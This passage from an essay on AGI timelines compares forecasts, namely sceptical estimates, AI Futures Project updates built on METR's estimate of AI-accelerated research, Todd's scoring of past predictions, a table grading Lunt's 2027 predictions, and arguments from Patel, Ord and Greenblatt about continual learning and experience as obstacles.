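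The most confident forecast comes from *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000, and its author later put the chance by the end of 2034 below 1 in 5,000. If AGI by 2032 had a 60% chance without the obstacle, the formula gives a total below 0.1% only if one is more than 99.8% sure that the obstacle exists and puts the chance of anyone overcoming it in seven years at about 0.1% or less. That second figure is several hundred times lower than Lindy's Law suggests for an advance like the transformer.

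The main argument is that AI learns too slowly. DeepMind's AlphaStar needed 60,000 years of simulated play to reach the top league of the video game *StarCraft II*. The post generously assumes that a human professional needs 23 years, which makes people about 2,600 times faster. The comparison favours people, because they learn a great deal about the world before they start playing, but a real gap remains. The gap may now be narrower for small problems. In the adapted setup for ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games in fewer actions than a typical successful player.

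Another of the post's arguments has held up less well. The post said that no language model had produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field, despite trillions of words of output, and doubted that even a millionfold increase in scale would change this. Six months later, OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture. The disproof alone doesn't make AGI by 2032 likely, but it is enough reason to abandon odds of 1 in 1,000.

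### Forecasts from trends and measured research speed

Other forecasters pay little attention to which abilities models lack, and ask how fast AI is improving and how much it speeds up its own development. On 10 November, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It concluded that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. It defines this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Beating experts at virtually all tasks is a higher bar than AGI as defined here.

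The update rests mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Counting the acceleration in doublings, the part due to AI is

$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.7$$

which matches the figure that Lifland and colleagues use. In August, even the most aggressive of their model's forecasts, Daniel Kokotajlo's, had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance.

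They then estimated the arrival of the superhuman researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's "research taste" in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in self-reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the shares of research tasks at each level of automation at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in speed from each point on an index of model ability | July or December 2027 |
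| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| Use their own full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the methods rely on the same estimate from METR. METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and at 1.3, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2. The estimate also covers a single company. Lifland and colleagues wrote the update quickly, and they describe their attempt to explain why their earlier model was wrong as highly preliminary.

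Research taste, the skill of judging which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, matters most here. It is close to what the sceptics mean by intuition. A straight-line extension assumes that taste will keep improving at its recent rate. If Lunt or Harth is right that something limits taste, the forecast should fail at this point, but so far it shows no sign of doing so. In the runs that fit METR's estimate, AI's taste in September 2026 typically matched that of a median human researcher.

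The project has moved its dates both later and earlier, and none of these changes came from a test of layered reasoning. *AI 2027* put the start of the takeoff in 2027, but by the end of 2025 Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding had slipped to late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it back to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts slightly after adding two new kinds of evidence to the model: how much AI speeds up software engineers and how much money AI companies earn.

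The AI 2027 scenario has been fairly accurate about pace. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the speed the scenario depicted. They later raised that figure to about 75%. At 65%, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, before accounting for slower growth in computing power and staff.

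Most other forecasters did worse, nearly always because they expected too little progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts were closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a forecaster who expected whatever they promised in six months to arrive in six to eighteen would have done well.

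Todd's forecasts were among the more bullish, but about half were still too low. In August 2025 Todd expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and they reached 94% by September 2026. The largest miss was in mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026, and Alpöge and Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, that November. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

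Part of Todd's explanation for the mistaken forecast concerns the reasoning gap. Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to rise more slowly, and had thought there might be a larger distance between hard problems with known answers and novel insights. In effect, the forecast was wrong partly because Todd had assumed a moderate version of the sceptics' obstacle.

This record supports short timelines less strongly than it might seem to. Most of the forecasts Todd scored concern tests, revenue and the length of tasks models can complete, because people can score those after 18 months. Todd and others correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Someone could accept all of Todd's figures and still expect AGI to take a long time if they thought the remaining obstacles lay in work that nobody measures well.

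### Lunt's predictions, a year before the deadline

*My AI Predictions for 2027* (Lunt, 2025) makes a long list of specific predictions about the end of 2027. They rest mainly on Lunt's view that language models would stop improving much because they lack deep thinking. The end of 2027 is still a year away, so "holding" below means only that a prediction hasn't failed yet.

| What Lunt expected by the end of 2027 | Position in December 2026 |
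|---|---|
| Nothing particularly scary happens | Disputed. Lifland and colleagues think the situation calls for an industry-wide pause |
| AI isn't meaningfully improving itself | Failing, if METR's estimate is roughly right |
| People still use "superintelligence" for something in the future | Holding |
| AI hasn't fully automated AI research, and people can still follow it | Holding |
| AI has no meaningful control over the daily running of companies | Probably holding |
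| AI doesn't outperform most AI researchers or coders | In doubt, given the estimate of research taste |
| AI doesn't substantially speed up software projects | Failing, at least at Anthropic |
| No team makes a 2025-quality game in one month by July 2027 | Open |
| AI hasn't taken many jobs outside a few fields | Holding, on Todd's account of employment |
| Models make mistakes that a five-year-old wouldn't | Partly right. They still miss some easy questions, but far fewer |
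| Most people accept that language models have levelled off | Failing |
| Models reason in text, not in internal states | Holding, though looped designs compute more between words |
| Most advances come from memory, reasoning and agency, not higher general intelligence | Hard to separate |
| AI works much longer without supervision | Came true early |
| AI beats many video games it hasn't played | Came true early for small puzzle games |
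| No important scientific breakthroughs except by accident | Failed in mathematics |
| No novel funny jokes, clever prose, great business ideas or products people want | Open, with no agreed test |
| No good books or respected articles by AI, but more slop | Open, with no agreed test |
| More complaints about AI-written code, while managers stay enthusiastic | Open, with no agreed measure |
| No useful humanoid robots | Open |
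| No car that drives well enough for its owner never to have to | Open |
| The market for AI companions at least doubles | Open |
| AI characters appear in some big-budget games | Open |
| No government body with the power to pause AI discusses doing so, and none of *AI 2027*'s other dramatic events happen | Open |
| Nobody knows how to align AI safely | Largely holding. Lifland and colleagues think companies aren't on track |

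Lunt also reported becoming less than 25% more productive as a programmer with AI, and thought that people who claimed larger gains were basically mistaken. That figure may have been right for Lunt's own work in 2025. But Lifland and colleagues point out that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast takes much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive, so the productivity gain at Anthropic is probably well above 25%.

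The predictions that are holding give Lunt's theory little support, because people who reject the theory made similar ones. Todd, who thought AGI by 2030 quite possible, also expected most of the economy to carry on as normal. The predictions about robots and AI companions are weak tests too, because they depend on hardware and on how lonely people are. The theory most directly predicts that language models would level off and that they wouldn't make scientific breakthroughs. The first prediction is failing, and the second has already failed in mathematics.

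### Whether AI could find the missing method itself

If AI speeds up research, it may also shorten the search for whatever AI lacks. One commenter on *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* thought an early AGI would most likely come about this way. Language models would get good enough to search for better algorithms, someone would use them to find one, and a model built on it would repeat the search more competently. Another commenter replied that language models couldn't do this, because in that commenter's experience they were great at retrieving ideas but terrible at suggesting them.

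The disagreement comes down to how much of the search AI can speed up. Say that people working alone would need $N$ years to find the method, that AI makes most of the work $s$ times as fast, and that a share $f$ of the work consists of original ideas that AI can't help with. The search then takes

$$N\left(f + \frac{1-f}{s}\right)$$

years. With $N = 10$, $f = 0$ and METR's implied speed-up of 1.7, the wait falls to about six years. At $s = 10$ it falls to one. But if half the work is original ideas, ten years never falls below five, however fast AI does the rest. That is the same limit as Benson-Tilsen's guess that a speed-up of much more than two was unlikely.

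METR's figure already includes whatever bottlenecks slow Anthropic's present research, so it is evidence that $f$ is not large for work of that kind. It is weaker evidence about a search for a new paradigm. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, said that progress in AI might consist mainly of small tweaks that anyone can test and keep if they help, in which case it could become explosive. Or it might depend on rare ideas on the scale of connectionism, the original proposal to model thought with networks of simple units. Ord said that AI hadn't yet shown it could produce ideas like that.

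In 2026 the unit distance model found a connection that specialists had missed, which makes it harder to assume that $f$ is close to one. New learning methods are also easier to check than most research, since one can train a model and see whether it improves. But the checks are expensive, and a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. On the evidence so far, someone who believes in the obstacle should expect AI to shorten the search, but has no good way to tell whether it will do so by a third or by nine tenths.

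### Forecasts that rest on other obstacles

Several forecasts that AGI is a long way off would not change even if everyone agreed that language models can reason. In a June 2025 essay from Dwarkesh Podcast, its host, Dwarkesh Patel, wrote of the written reasoning of o3 and Gemini 2.5, "It's actually reasoning!" Patel thought models were held back because they don't learn on the job, and compared using one to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after a single mistake and handing written notes to the next.

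Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. He also predicted that the yearly chance of AGI will fall sharply after 2030, because companies can't keep quadrupling their computing power every year. A modest delay in getting AI to learn this way could therefore turn into a long one. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that many researchers consider the lack of continual learning a big roadblock to general-purpose AI, if not the biggest.

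A co-author of *AI 2027* replied to Patel that they disagreed seriously about only this one obstacle. The co-author gave even odds that AI would learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028, reasoning that automated research would produce within months the advances Patel expected in 2032. The November estimate of research speed could therefore weaken Patel's forecast but not Harth's. If AI is making research 1.7 times as fast, the remaining work on continual learning should take correspondingly less time, unless it is mostly the kind AI can't speed up.

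Ord's median date for "transformative AI" is 2038. He gave it on 2 July 2026, after the unit distance result but before the Riemann proof and METR's estimate. By transformative AI he means systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that at least double the pace of science and technology. A machine could match capable people in most work years before it met that standard, so 2038 isn't directly comparable with a date for AGI. He also couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

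Ord's forecast rests partly on doubts about whether AI can have original ideas and invent new theories, as Claude Shannon invented information theory. But much of the delay he expects comes from the need for experience. He compares a superintelligent system leaving the data centre to the most gifted graduate in history, who would still have to apply for entry-level jobs because it wouldn't yet know how a particular company works or whom to trust. He thinks gaining this experience could add between six months and twenty years, depending on the job. Copies of the system could pool what they learn, but they couldn't gain experience of a business cycle before it happened.

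Greenblatt also changed his timeline for reasons unrelated to tests of chained facts, even though he ran some of the most informative ones. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) looked instead at the length of software tasks that models complete half the time. That length had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically, but this was still slower than the very fast progress he had thought possible for that year.

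In the reply to Patel, Greenblatt also questioned how separate these obstacles are. People learn on the job largely by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting from very few examples. Current models are worse at both, though he regards the difference as one of degree. Harth thinks language models lack the ability to judge their own work without outside feedback. A forecaster who no longer sees reasoning as an obstacle, but still sees learning on the job as one, therefore still accepts much of Harth's argument.
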